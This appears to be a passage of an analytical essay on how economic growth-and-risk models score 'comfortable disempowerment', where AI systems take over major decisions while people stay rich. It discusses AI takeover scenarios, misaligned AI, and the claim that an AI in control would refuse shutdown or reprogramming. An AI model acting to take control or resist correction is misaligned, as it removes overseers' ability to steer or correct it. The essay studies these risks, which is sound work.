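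Delay weakens the planner's preference for comfortable disempowerment. Suppose consumption in both futures with AI grows at 2% for 20 years before speeding up to 5% or 10%. With γ = 2, the future that people steer scores 329.8 and the powerless one 332.5. The planner would accept 0.8% of extra extinction risk for the powerless future, about half as much as before. The cutoff for adopting AI on the powerless path falls from 4.9% to 2.3%. Jones also expects weak links to bring some harms sooner, because a person who misuses AI may need to break only one link, such as the financial system or a virology laboratory.

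Jones's slides from 2025 and 2026 come closer than his paper to the question of who holds power. Under the heading of existential risk, they quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks how humans can keep power over more powerful entities forever. But the calculations in the slides count only deaths as harm, so they would show no harm if humans lost all power but nobody died.

Two papers criticize this gap. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* objects that models like Jones's assume a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with human goals, will harm people. Comfortable disempowerment complicates that assumption because people might lose control to such a system and still live well. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls the models indispensable but argues that consumption, aggregate utility and survival leave much of a good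 life unspecified in a world with artificial general intelligence. This objection applies more strongly to using the scores as a complete measure of a good future than to using them to study the trade-off between growth and death, which was Jones's purpose.

### What published extensions change

Houlden makes the simpler model more realistic by letting the economy grow at 2% a year when AI is off and spreading the extinction risk over the years AI runs. In one case with nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another, the planner no longer uses AI. AI adds less when the economy would grow without it. For the same reason, the planner would accept a 4.9% risk of extinction to reach the powerless world when the alternative is no AI, but only 1.7% when people can steer AI and still have 5% growth.

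Houlden also considers a six-month pause to make AI safer, which lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9% before AI produces 30% growth. The effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. The pause helps only when curvature is fairly low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. In August 2025, Houlden disclosed an error in his first calculations of the best length for a pause. With the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile in cases where the original result was no pause. A pause might also postpone a permanent loss of human control or give people time to prevent it, but Houlden's model leaves out this benefit because extinction is the only disaster it includes.

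Population can change the results more than either of these extensions. Houlden shows that if population grows at rate n while AI runs, the stopping rule becomes v(c) = g/(δ − n). Population growth offsets extinction risk one for one, so if n is at least as high as δ, running the AI for another year never lowers the expected score. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by the pseudonymous harsimony (2024), makes a similar change to the richer model, on the grounds that an AI capable of doubling lifespans could surely also affect the birth rate. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable extinction risk is 52%, compared with 30% in the original model.

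The definition of comfortable disempowerment doesn't specify population growth, so these results apply directly to it. Suppose the disempowered world has 10% growth, 1% mortality, and enough births for its population to grow one percentage point faster than in a future that people control. With γ = 2, the faster population growth raises its score from 341.7 to 691, and the planner would accept a 51% chance of extinction to reach it. AI systems could raise the score more by encouraging people to have more children than by making everyone infinitely rich.

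harsimony regards this appetite for risk as a flaw and tries two versions in which each additional person counts for less. Using the logarithm of population reduces the acceptable risk to 36%. A more strongly curved function reduces it to 8%, close to Jones's 7.1% for a singularity with unchanged mortality. The logarithmic version has a problem, however. Its derivation sets the starting population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the people alive at the start contribute nothing to the score. Counting 8 billion individuals would instead give a starting value of about 23, and faster population growth would then matter much less. An acceptable risk of extinction should not depend on the unit in which an analyst counts people.

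Two suggestions in these extensions would affect comfortable disempowerment more directly, because they would allow AI to change ū. Houlden relays Trammell's point that ū may rise over time as new products appear, since unlimited wealth buys a better life today than it did a thousand years ago. That would further raise the score of a rich but powerless world. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* proposes letting AI alter parts of the utility function, but does not work out an example. An analyst could use the same method to lower ū for people who have lost power. With γ = 2, even a small permanent reduction would make the future that people steer score higher, because the reduction would last long after the powerless world's advantage from faster growth had faded.

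## Scoring it in a model where AI takes over all major decisions

Jones's models contain no event in which people lose control, so an analyst has to add comfortable disempowerment to them. Growiec and Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, include such an event in their model. In what they call an AI takeover, AI systems begin to make the most important decisions on their own, and people can no longer interfere. As in Kulveit and colleagues' account, people may hand over these decisions voluntarily. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible because AI capabilities would keep growing much faster than human ones. *Economic Modelling* published their paper in 2026, according to Growiec's publication list.

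### The decision tree

Growiec and Prettner arrange the possible futures in a tree with four forks, each with its own probability:

1. Transformative AI arrives by some chosen date (p₁). This means AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.
2. The AI takes over (p₂).
3. The AI is misaligned (p₃), so its goals conflict with the long-run flourishing of humanity.
4. The AI starts out aligned but cannot correct its goals when circumstances change (p₄).

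Each probability applies only if the tree has reached that fork. Two paths lead to doom, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The good kind of takeover, called cornucopia, requires an AI that is aligned and stays aligned. Growiec's seminar slides, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), give its probability as p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄), where p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that it is not aligned, and p₄ that it does not stay aligned. If transformative AI never arrives or never takes over, people stay in charge. If takeover is certain and p₃ and p₄ are both 10%, the probability of cornucopia is 81% and that of doom is 19%.

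Growiec and Prettner call an AI that passes the last fork "corrigible". In AI research, the word usually describes an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, but here it means an AI that corrects itself. Its goals adapt as it learns more about what people need, and they persist when it rewrites its own software. Growiec and Prettner also argue that an AI in control would not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. Even in cornucopia, then, people who come to want a different kind of society would depend on the AI to notice and agree.

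Cornucopia therefore meets the conditions for comfortable disempowerment on survival, consumption and power. The model leaves out ordinary deaths, so it does not show whether people live longer.

A takeover can also fail in five ways. The AI's goal may leave out people entirely, so that it uses the world's energy for something else, such as making paperclips. It may pursue human consumption but define it too narrowly, omitting something people need to survive, or too broadly, including something lethal, such as a new addictive drug. It may ignore side effects of growth that slowly become dangerous. Or it may stop working and leave people dependent on robot factories that they don't know how to run. In every case but the first, people might live in comfort for decades before the disaster.

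### Why fast growth needs a takeover

The model divides all inputs to production into hardware and software. Hardware, which includes machines, robots and computer chips, performs physical actions. Software, which includes human thinking as well as digital programs, supplies the instructions. Production needs both, and more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other.

As long as some necessary task requires a person, human thinking limits economic growth. Suppose a factory needs one machine operation and one manager's approval for every unit of output. If machine operations grow at 30% a year and approvals at 2%, output eventually grows at 2%. If software can do every task, this limit disappears, and the economy grows about as fast as chips and robots accumulate.

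Production depends partly on decisions made by managers, politicians and generals. If people keep making these decisions, the decisions become the bottleneck, so fully automating the economy means automating this work too. This is why Growiec and Prettner think explosive growth requires a takeover. They set growth without one at 1.75% a year, based on historical data. The historical growth of computing power suggests 20% to 30% with a takeover, and they try values from 5% to 40%. The high figures assume that energy and other physical inputs keep up.

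This argument shows that people can't approve every important decision in an economy growing at 30%, but not that they have to give up the power to reverse those decisions. Delegation, in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense, could be enough, since voters can choose a government every four years without machines having to wait for their approval before each operation.

Growiec and Prettner don't expect a partly controlled economy to last, because competition gives firms and armies a reason to remove human control wherever doing so would make them more effective. They may be right, but their prediction would fail if governments managed to enforce a common limit, and nothing in the production model rules that out.

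In the decision tree, transformative AI raises growth above what narrower AI would deliver even if it never takes over. The welfare calculations also leave out this benefit of AI under human control, because they assume 1.75% growth in every future without a takeover.

### Why the planner prefers an aligned takeover

Growiec and Prettner write θ for the curvature γ. Their flow utility is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1−γ)

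or log C when γ = 1. C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence, the level below which a person dies. A life at exactly subsistence has a utility of zero, the same as death.

They compare two scores:

W₀ = ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(C₀e^(gt)) dt

W_A = ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(C₀e^(g_AI·t)) dt

W₀ is the score without a takeover, and W_A is the score for cornucopia. Both integrals run from the moment of takeover to infinity. C₀ is consumption at that moment, g is the growth rate of 1.75%, and g_AI is the higher growth rate that AI control makes possible. Humanity is certain to survive in both futures.

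The two integrals differ only in the growth rate. Both futures start with the same consumption, and at every later moment people in cornucopia have more. Utility rises with consumption and the discount weights are identical, so W_A has to be larger. For γ above 1, the difference is

W_A − W₀ = [C₀^(1−γ) / (γ−1)] · [1/(ρ + (γ−1)g) − 1/(ρ + (γ−1)g_AI)]

This is positive whenever g_AI exceeds g. Growiec and Prettner accordingly write that an aligned and corrigible takeover is "always strictly preferred" to no takeover. (There is one technical exception. When γ is below 1 and the planner is very patient, both scores can be infinite, and the comparison breaks down.)

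They explain the result by saying that growth accelerates without additional costs or risks, which is an assumption of the model. As in Jones's models, losing control does not in itself lower well-being. But here the only effect of giving up control on the score of a good takeover is to raise the growth rate, so powerlessness increases well-being in the model.

W_A also leaves out some ways people might suffer from having no say. Growiec, like Kulveit and colleagues, expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero. People would then live on whatever the AI or the owners of capital passed on to them, yet in W_A their consumption grows as fast as the economy.

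Even an aligned AI would have to settle questions on which people disagree. Growiec and Prettner note that an AI that maximises total well-being might create an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. An AI that maximises average well-being might restrict births or even kill people, and one that cares only about the worst-off person would redistribute until everyone had the same. They conclude that dystopian outcomes for many people remain plausible even if the AI's goals match human goals in principle. People who kept control could reject plans that led to such outcomes. W_A is calculated for a single representative consumer, so it doesn't reflect these plans or people's inability to reject them.

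### How much doom the planner tolerates

Growiec and Prettner first model the risk of doom by supposing that a misaligned AI kills everyone at once. A takeover is then worth (1 − p₃)W_A, and the planner is indifferent between accepting and avoiding it when p₃ equals 1 − W₀/W_A. This threshold plays the same role as Jones's risk cutoff. They then suppose that extinction is certain but comes later, and calculate the earliest extinction date at which the planner would still choose a takeover. The table gives both results for a discount rate of 3%.

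| Curvature γ | Tolerated risk, 5% growth | Tolerated risk, 30% growth | Earliest tolerated extinction, 5% growth | Earliest tolerated extinction, 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | any below 100% | 62 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 8.7% | 45% | 92 years | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.28% | 228 years | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.0012% | 404 years | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner's baseline has a curvature of γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%. At these values, the planner tolerates a misalignment probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%. One sentence in the April 2026 version of the paper misprints this as 0.0028%, but the paper's discussion of the results and its formula both give 0.28%. The table of tolerated risks also has an error in the cell for γ = 1.5, 5% growth and a 1% discount rate. It repeats the value for 10% growth, but the formula gives about 0.114%.

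The 0.28% and the 196 years are almost the same result. At a discount rate of 3%, everything that happens after year 196 carries 0.28% of the planner's total weight, so certain extinction in year 196 lowers the planner's score about as much as a 0.28% chance of extinction today. A world where people are rich and powerless for 196 years and then go extinct scores the same as one where people stay in control forever with 1.75% growth.

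An AI that goes wrong only after 50 years lowers the score less, because people enjoy abundance until then. When there is also a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction, the baseline planner accepts a 1.2% chance that the AI cannot correct itself and everyone dies in year 50.

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their table supports this for logarithmic utility. With 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the tolerated risk from 45% to 88%. But with γ = 1.5, the same change lowers the tolerated risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Patience also lowers Jones's cutoff for a singularity when γ = 2 and mortality is unchanged.

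The tolerated risk falls further if people can use transformative AI without losing control. If growth under human control is 5% instead of 1.75%, and the other baseline values are unchanged, the planner would accept a 0.17% risk of extinction to have AI take over and raise growth to 30%.

### Near the ceiling from the start

These small percentages depend heavily on C₀, today's consumption as a multiple of subsistence. Growiec and Prettner don't state its value, but setting it to about 47,000 reproduces their tolerated risks at all four curvatures.

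Taken literally, the model implies that people today consume 47,000 times what they need to stay alive. The number looks like annual consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year, but the model's results are the same wherever it came from. With γ = 1.5, flow utility cannot exceed 2, and a person today already has 1.991. Twenty years of 30% growth would make people about 400 times richer but raise their yearly well-being by less than half a percent. Even immediate infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of only 0.36%.

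The same choice makes a year of life worth far more than Jones assumes. Applying his formula for v(c) to Growiec and Prettner's utility function gives 2(√C₀ − 1) for γ = 1.5, or about 432 years of consumption, while Jones uses 6. At $40,000 of consumption a year, that is about $17 million for a year of life, compared with his $250,000.

The next table shows the tolerated risk if C₀ is instead set so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption. Growth with a takeover is 30% and the discount rate is 3%.

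| Curvature γ | Today's utility as a share of the ceiling | A year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerated risk | Tolerated risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no ceiling | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 99.5% | 432 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 99.998% | 47,000 | 0.0012% | 7.8% |

For γ = 1.5, the tolerated risk rises more than fiftyfold. A less drastic change also has a large effect. If subsistence cost $400 a year (a little over a dollar a day), C₀ would be 100 for someone consuming $40,000, and the planner would tolerate a 6.2% risk.

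Growiec and Prettner describe their results as robust to a wide variety of parameter choices. They vary the curvature, the discount rate and the growth rate, but hold C₀ fixed throughout. At realistic curvatures, C₀ affects the tolerated risk more than the growth rate does. Raising growth from 5% to 40% increases the tolerated risk less than threefold when γ = 1.5. The figure of 0.28% as the risk a sensible society should accept therefore depends on a value of life that people's spending on safety doesn't support.

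Cornucopia beats human control at any starting level C₀, because W_A always exceeds W₀, but C₀ does affect the margin. With the original value, the scores are 66.62 for cornucopia and 66.43 for human control, so even a very small penalty for powerlessness would reverse the order. Using Jones's value of life, which makes extinction count for less in the model, widens the gap to 63.9 against 53.8.

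### One world with two scores

Growiec and Prettner define p(doom) in words as the probability of "human extinction or permanent disempowerment". They also say that a takeover is irreversible and that people cannot interfere afterward. Read literally, these statements make every takeover a form of doom, including cornucopia. The probability of doom would then be p₁p₂, which would be 100% instead of 19% in the example where takeover is certain.

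They clearly don't intend this. In a footnote, they count among existential risks scenarios in which people survive but are locked into a "drastically inferior state of affairs" and can no longer develop a civilization. On that reading, cornucopia is not an existential risk because life in it is so good. But the dispute is about whether a rich life without any power over society is drastically inferior, and we can't settle that with a utility function that contains only consumption.

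The scoring problem appears when an AI is misaligned but people live well. Suppose the AI pursues its own project and keeps humanity comfortable with little effort. Its goals conflict with human flourishing because it would never let people redirect society, but everyone survives and consumption grows at 30%. On Growiec and Prettner's baseline values, this world scores 0, the same as extinction, if an analyst goes by the branch of the tree. If they go by what people consume, it scores 66.62, which is higher than any future that people steer at 1.75% growth.

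Growiec and Prettner might reply that such a world is unlikely to last, since a misaligned AI would keep seeking more energy and would eventually take what people need. That affects how likely such a world is or what happens to it later, but it doesn't change the score of the comfortable version.

The baseline planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of doom. If the comfortable misaligned world has a 1% chance and cornucopia the other 99%, the planner rejects AI when the misaligned world counts as doom and accepts AI when that world is scored by its consumption. *Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024) describes the arrival of transformative AI as a threshold beyond which civilization will either grow much faster or vanish. In those terms, the comfortable misaligned world belongs with faster growth, because humanity survives in it.

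Loss of agency appears once more in the paper, among the side effects of growth that may accumulate under AI rule. Growiec and Prettner also list loss of purpose in an automated world, loss of social ties, and mental or physical suffering under a dystopian AI. They add that the result could be permanent incapacitation instead of extinction, and they compare people in that state to animals in a zoo. In the equations, however, all of this enters through the hazard rate, so someone who has lost all agency still gets the full utility of their consumption until the disaster strikes, and zero afterward.

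The planner is nonetheless very sensitive to disempowerment as a cause of death. In one version of the calculation, the yearly hazard rises with consumption towards an upper limit. With the baseline values, the planner prefers no takeover if that limit is above about 0.009%, or roughly 1 in 11,000 a year. So despair caused by powerlessness would lower the score if it added even a small yearly risk of extinction, but not if people despaired and still lived to old age.

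The paper's account of an AI that pursues too narrow a version of consumption suggests another way to model the loss. Such an AI cuts whatever its goal omits to the minimum, because supplying it uses resources without advancing the goal. The paper's examples are necessities, such as oxygen and fresh water, so people die. But the omitted good could also be a say in how society works. People would survive without it, and the planner would not object, because the planner's utility function omits it too.

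Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption people would give up to remove a risk of doom. They do this only for logarithmic utility, because with higher curvature the planner would give up almost everything or refuse AI. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. If that 10% were instead the chance of the comfortable misaligned world, an analyst who scored that world as doom would get the same 87.5%. The benchmark in this calculation is cornucopia, which people cannot steer either, so they would be giving up that consumption without gaining control.

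## Scoring it in models of safety spending and delayed adoption

In Jones's *The AI Dilemma* and Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner can choose how much AI risk to take but can't make AI safer. In other economists' models, society can reduce the risk by paying for safety or adopting AI slowly. Someone has to decide how much to pay and how long to wait, so control over institutions could affect the score even if people don't value control itself.

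### How growth can make people safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk of catastrophe. In their simplest model, each level of technology has its own hazard rate. A stage with a yearly risk of 0.1% adds a total risk of about 5% if a society takes 50 years to pass through it, and about 2.5% if it takes 25. A society that stays at that stage forever faces the 0.1% risk every year, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Speed helps only if later technologies bring the hazard rate down towards zero, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed.

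Their main model gives a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Society could consume an amount A, which grows with technology, but it consumes only a share x and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

Here δ̄ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly consuming a larger share raises it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α. A society can then lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending everything that new technology adds on safety.

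While people are poor, the planner lets them consume everything, and the hazard rises with technology. Once they are rich, extra consumption adds little to their well-being and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. The hazard so rises and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern in pollution. Under the planner's best policy, humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if the curvature γ is above 1.

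The simulation uses γ = 1.5, growth of 2%, a discount rate of 2% and a current hazard rate of about 0.1% a year. Under these assumptions, humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. In the long run, the model's formulas imply that each year the share people consume shrinks by 1.2%, consumption still grows by 0.8%, and the hazard rate falls by 0.4%.

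These equations come from the December 2024 version. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a later version, from January 2026.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out limits to the argument. It depends on faster progress bringing safety measures forward along with the dangers. In one of their examples, safety policy improves on a fixed schedule, and speeding up technology alone reduces the chance of lasting survival to zero. The danger may also come from developing a technology rather than from having it. In that case, running an experiment sooner might not change its risk, and running many experiments at once could be more dangerous than running them in turn. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026),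 an essay for business readers, the December 2025 version concludes that the safest growth rate may then be finite, but that it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

### A powerless world that is also safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's definition of catastrophe covers a surviving but powerless humanity only if it is also desperately poor. They describe a fall in consumption to zero as the destruction of civilization by other means.

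In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, comfortable disempowerment would score far above death. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 2 is the ceiling, a person's flow utility is 1.33 a year today and 1.79 at ten times today's consumption, whoever runs the government. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, describes what Toby Ord calls a "world in chains" as permanent totalitarian rule that effectively ends human potential. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equations would count even that as survival if its subjects consumed enough.

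Faster growth under AI rule would raise the score further. Growth makes survivors richer, as in Jones's models, but here it also makes survival more likely. If growth speeds up permanently and nothing else changes, total risk falls in proportion, because society spends less time at each level of technology. The probability of lasting survival would rise from the simulated 65% to 84% at 5% growth and 92% at 10%. The planner would also spend more on safety, which would raise both figures a little. If people can steer AI only at 5% growth and AI rule allows 10%, the world under AI rule would be both richer and safer.

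But the safety depends on who chooses x. Suppose AI systems spent nothing on safety and people could no longer force them to. The chance of catastrophe would pass one half after about 135 years at 2% growth, but after only about 43 years at 10% growth, because dangerous technologies would arrive sooner and nobody would pay to contain them. Losing control would then lower the score by raising the hazard rate.

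AI rule could also reduce the risk. A government run by AI might write safety rules as fast as laboratories created new dangers, while a parliament might fall behind. An AI that cared more about the distant future than people do would also give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model gives no reason to expect AI rule to reduce the risk rather than increase it. 2PM advises business readers to express caution by steering rather than braking, but people in comfortable disempowerment can do neither.

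In the model's best future, most of the economy ends up serving something other than consumption. If the share of output that people consume shrinks by 1.2% a year, it halves about every 58 years. Kulveit and colleagues expect much the same under disempowerment, when AI systems build infrastructure for their own operations. The two economies differ in the model only if the safety spending lowers the hazard rate and the AI infrastructure doesn't.

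### What a safety budget would pay for

Jones turns to safety spending directly in his 2025 paper. He assumes that AI is coming and asks how much of its income a society should spend to make extinction less likely. The risk comes once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η · δ · Ṽ

The first factor, η, is the percentage by which extinction risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the extinction risk, and the third is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones puts this value at 180 by dividing $10 million by yearly consumption of $56,000. With cautious values of 0.01 for η and 1% for the risk, the product is 1.8%, so spending almost 2% of GDP a year would be worthwhile.

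Jones's full calculation gives much larger numbers. He assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. With a curvature of 2 and no weight on future generations, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. When Jones draws the uncertain values at random, the average best budget is above 8% of GDP, and spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most cases. The published chapter repeats the conclusion about spending at least 1%. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

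The baseline figure in the March 2025 version looks too high for a 1% risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of consumption. This spending reduces extinction risk by a third of a percentage point on Jones's assumptions. He values remaining life at about 120 years of consumption, after allowing for the ten-year wait and for discounting, so the benefit is about 0.4 years. The calculation seems to include one year of the sacrifice instead of all ten.

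If all ten years count, the best budget is 15.8% for a risk of 10% and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. For a risk of 1%, with Jones's other baseline values, the best budget is zero. The case for heavy spending therefore depends on higher estimates of the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

None of this money is meant to prevent comfortable disempowerment, though some of it may do so by accident. Suppose one project screens orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can build a deadly virus, and another keeps courts and ministries able to overrule the AI systems they use. If the second project doesn't lower the chance that everyone dies, its η is zero and it gets no money, however likely disempowerment is.

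Counting disempowerment as extinction could roughly double the best safety budget. Suppose there is a 5% chance of extinction and a separate 5% chance of comfortable disempowerment, and the same spending reduces both equally well. When all ten years of cost are counted, the best budget is about 8% of GDP if disempowerment is classed as a success and about 16% if it is classed as a form of extinction.

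In practice, some of the spending might protect human control anyway. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, describes the two worst cases that concern Jones: someone uses AI to make something like a supervirus, or a superintelligent AI wipes people out, perhaps without malice. Research that prevents the second case may also stop an AI from seizing power. It would do less against the slow decline in human control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Safer AI might even speed up that decline, since firms and governments would have fewer reasons to keep people involved.

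Jones points out that faster growth raises the value of future life. With his value of life and a curvature of 2, unlimited wealth would raise the value of future life by about a fifth. Under his formula, a planner who expected humans to lose power to AI but become very wealthy would therefore spend more on preventing extinction beforehand.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. National governments are the obvious candidates, but each could leave the cost to the others, because a country that prevents extinction protects everyone. Chevalier looks at defence against asteroids to see what governments do in practice. She generously estimates that the United States spent $3 billion to cut the chance of a collision that would wipe out its population by about 1 in 80,000 over ten years. This implies it valued a life at around $0.75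 million, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's calculation. Yet in a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

Chevalier's evidence weakens the case that people need power to be safe. Americans can vote, and most of them want protection from asteroids, yet their government spends far less than the formula recommends. An AI-run government would do worse only if it spent very little. But voters who came to understand a danger could still demand more protection, an option they would lose if disempowered.

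### Damage that people survive

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), the bad outcome is social damage from the misuse of a new technology such as generative AI. The technology raises productivity in many sectors, and society learns over time how dangerous it is. Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. They also find, in Jones's summary, that delay can be best when the costs are irreversible.

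A made-up example shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose AI would add 10 units a year to the economy forever, but there is a 10% chance it would also do 40 units of damage a year. After five years, society will know whether AI does the damage, whether or not it has adopted it. The table gives the expected value of each choice at a discount rate of 2%. In the last row, the danger is a loss of control that leaves output intact, which the analyst has entered as zero damage.

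| | Adopt now | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|
| Society can withdraw a harmful technology | 436 | 407 |
| Society can't withdraw it | 300 | 407 |
| The only harm is lost control, entered as zero | 500 | 452 |

Society should adopt the technology at once if it can withdraw it when things go wrong, and wait if it can't. Comfortable disempowerment is permanent by definition, but if the loss from it is scored as zero, its permanence is no reason to wait. In the last row, waiting only postpones the gains.

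Acemoglu and Lensman's model is easier to adapt to comfortable disempowerment than the others because people in it can suffer damage and go on living. The term "social damages" is broad enough to include a loss of control, so an analyst who put a figure on that loss could enter it without changing the rest of the model. An analyst who counted only lost output would enter zero.

The size of the damage entered for disempowerment also determines whether faster growth favors AI rule. Acemoglu and Lensman find that if damages are large and proportional to the new technology's productivity, a higher growth rate calls for slower adoption. This reverses the pattern in Jones's models, where faster growth makes the powerless world more attractive. The loss of control might grow with productivity if more capable systems took over more decisions. It might also stay the same size, since a vote that changes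 nothing is as useless in a rich country as in a poor one. In that case, the gains from a productive enough technology would outweigh the loss, at least if well-being has no ceiling.

In an online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman derive a threshold for how much damage society should accept from a new technology. The threshold is lower when the old technology improves faster, because society then loses less by going without the new one. For the same reason, Jones's planner accepts less extinction risk to reach the powerless world when people can already have 5% growth under their own control.

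If society judges the danger of AI by watching for damage, years of rising output and public calm in this scenario will look like evidence that AI is safe, and society will adopt it faster. But people can't tell from those years whether they could still reverse course. To find out, somebody would have to try, for example by taking back control of a ministry from its AI systems for a month and seeing whether it still worked.

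Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt the technology inefficiently when they don't bear the full social damage, and that applying the same rule to every sector helps but generally isn't enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively prefer a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors. If the risk is a loss of human control, the dangerous sectors would probably be courts, ministries, police forces and armies, where little of the damage would show up in output.

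### Newer models and survivable losses

Two models from 2026 include only one bad outcome. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Spending on safety lowers "doom risk" but delays the firm's arrival at AGI. When more firms share the same resources, they put more into speed, and doom risk rises. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This result supports Kulveit and colleagues' point that competition can produce an outcome nobody would choose. But because the model has only one kind of doom, an analyst has to count comfortable disempowerment either as doom or as a safe arrival.

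*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) covers the period in which AI capabilities take off. Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, it separates the risk of staying at a given level of capability from the risk of moving to the next one. Safety research builds up knowledge that scales down both risks. The reference case has a 75% probability of catastrophe, a figure from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. If safety knowledge halved the hazard throughout, that probability would fall to 50%. Every other outcome counts as survival, so comfortable disempowerment does too, unless the forecasters meant catastrophe to include it.

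In an older line of work, people survive the catastrophe but are worse off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite studies by Martin and Pindyck, among others, of disasters equivalent to cutting consumption by a fixed percentage. An analyst could naturally enter comfortable disempowerment in the same way, as a loss worth, say, 9% of consumption. But that percentage stays the same however rich people become. With γ above 1, a fixed loss of well-being is worth a larger share of consumption to richer people, so keeping the 9% would make the loss look smaller and smaller as people got richer.

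The table collects the scores from all these models. "Success" means people in comfortable disempowerment get the full well-being their consumption provides.

| Model | Bad outcome | Effect in the equations | Score of comfortable disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, *The AI Dilemma* | AI kills everyone | Well-being falls to zero | Success, and better than human control if it brings faster growth or longer lives |
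| Growiec and Prettner | A misaligned AI takes over and everyone dies | Well-being falls to zero when the disaster strikes | Success if the AI is aligned. If it is misaligned, zero by the decision tree but success by consumption |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Extinction, or an equally complete loss of welfare | Well-being falls to zero when the disaster strikes | Success, with better odds of survival if growth is faster and AI systems still pay for safety |
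| Jones on safety spending | AI kills everyone at the end of a period | All later well-being is lost | Success, so preventing it gets no budget |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Social damage from misuse | Damage reduces the gains from AI | Success if only lost output counts, otherwise success minus the analyst's figure for lost control |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Doom | Doom reduces the expected value of reaching AGI | Success unless the analyst counts it as doom |
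| *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* | Catastrophe during the takeoff | The probability of survival falls | Success unless the risk estimate already includes it |
| Models of consumption cuts | A disaster that people survive | Consumption falls by a fixed percentage | Success minus that percentage |

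## Finding the assumptions that make it a success

Most growth-risk models score comfortable disempowerment as a success, and often as a greater success than a future that people steer. An analyst can find out which assumptions produce this result by changing them one at a time and checking whether it still holds. Growth theory has a well-known example. A leading model of the early 1950s, by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, implied that economies sit on a knife-edge, where a slight change in saving or workforce growth would bring growing unemployment or prolonged inflation. In 1956, Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* kept all the model's assumptions except one, that firms need a fixed amount of labour for each machine. The knife-edge disappeared once firms in the model could swap machines for workers.

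Solow calls an assumption crucial if a theory's conclusions are sensitive to it. He writes that all theories make assumptions that are not quite true, but that the crucial ones should be reasonably realistic.

The tests below start from Jones's richer model with γ = 2, in which comfortable disempowerment with 10% growth and unchanged mortality scores 341.7. The scenario counts as a success if it scores higher than a future without AI, which scores 325. A harder standard is to score above 335.7, the score for a future in which people steer AI and consumption grows at 5%.

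### Utility has no term for control

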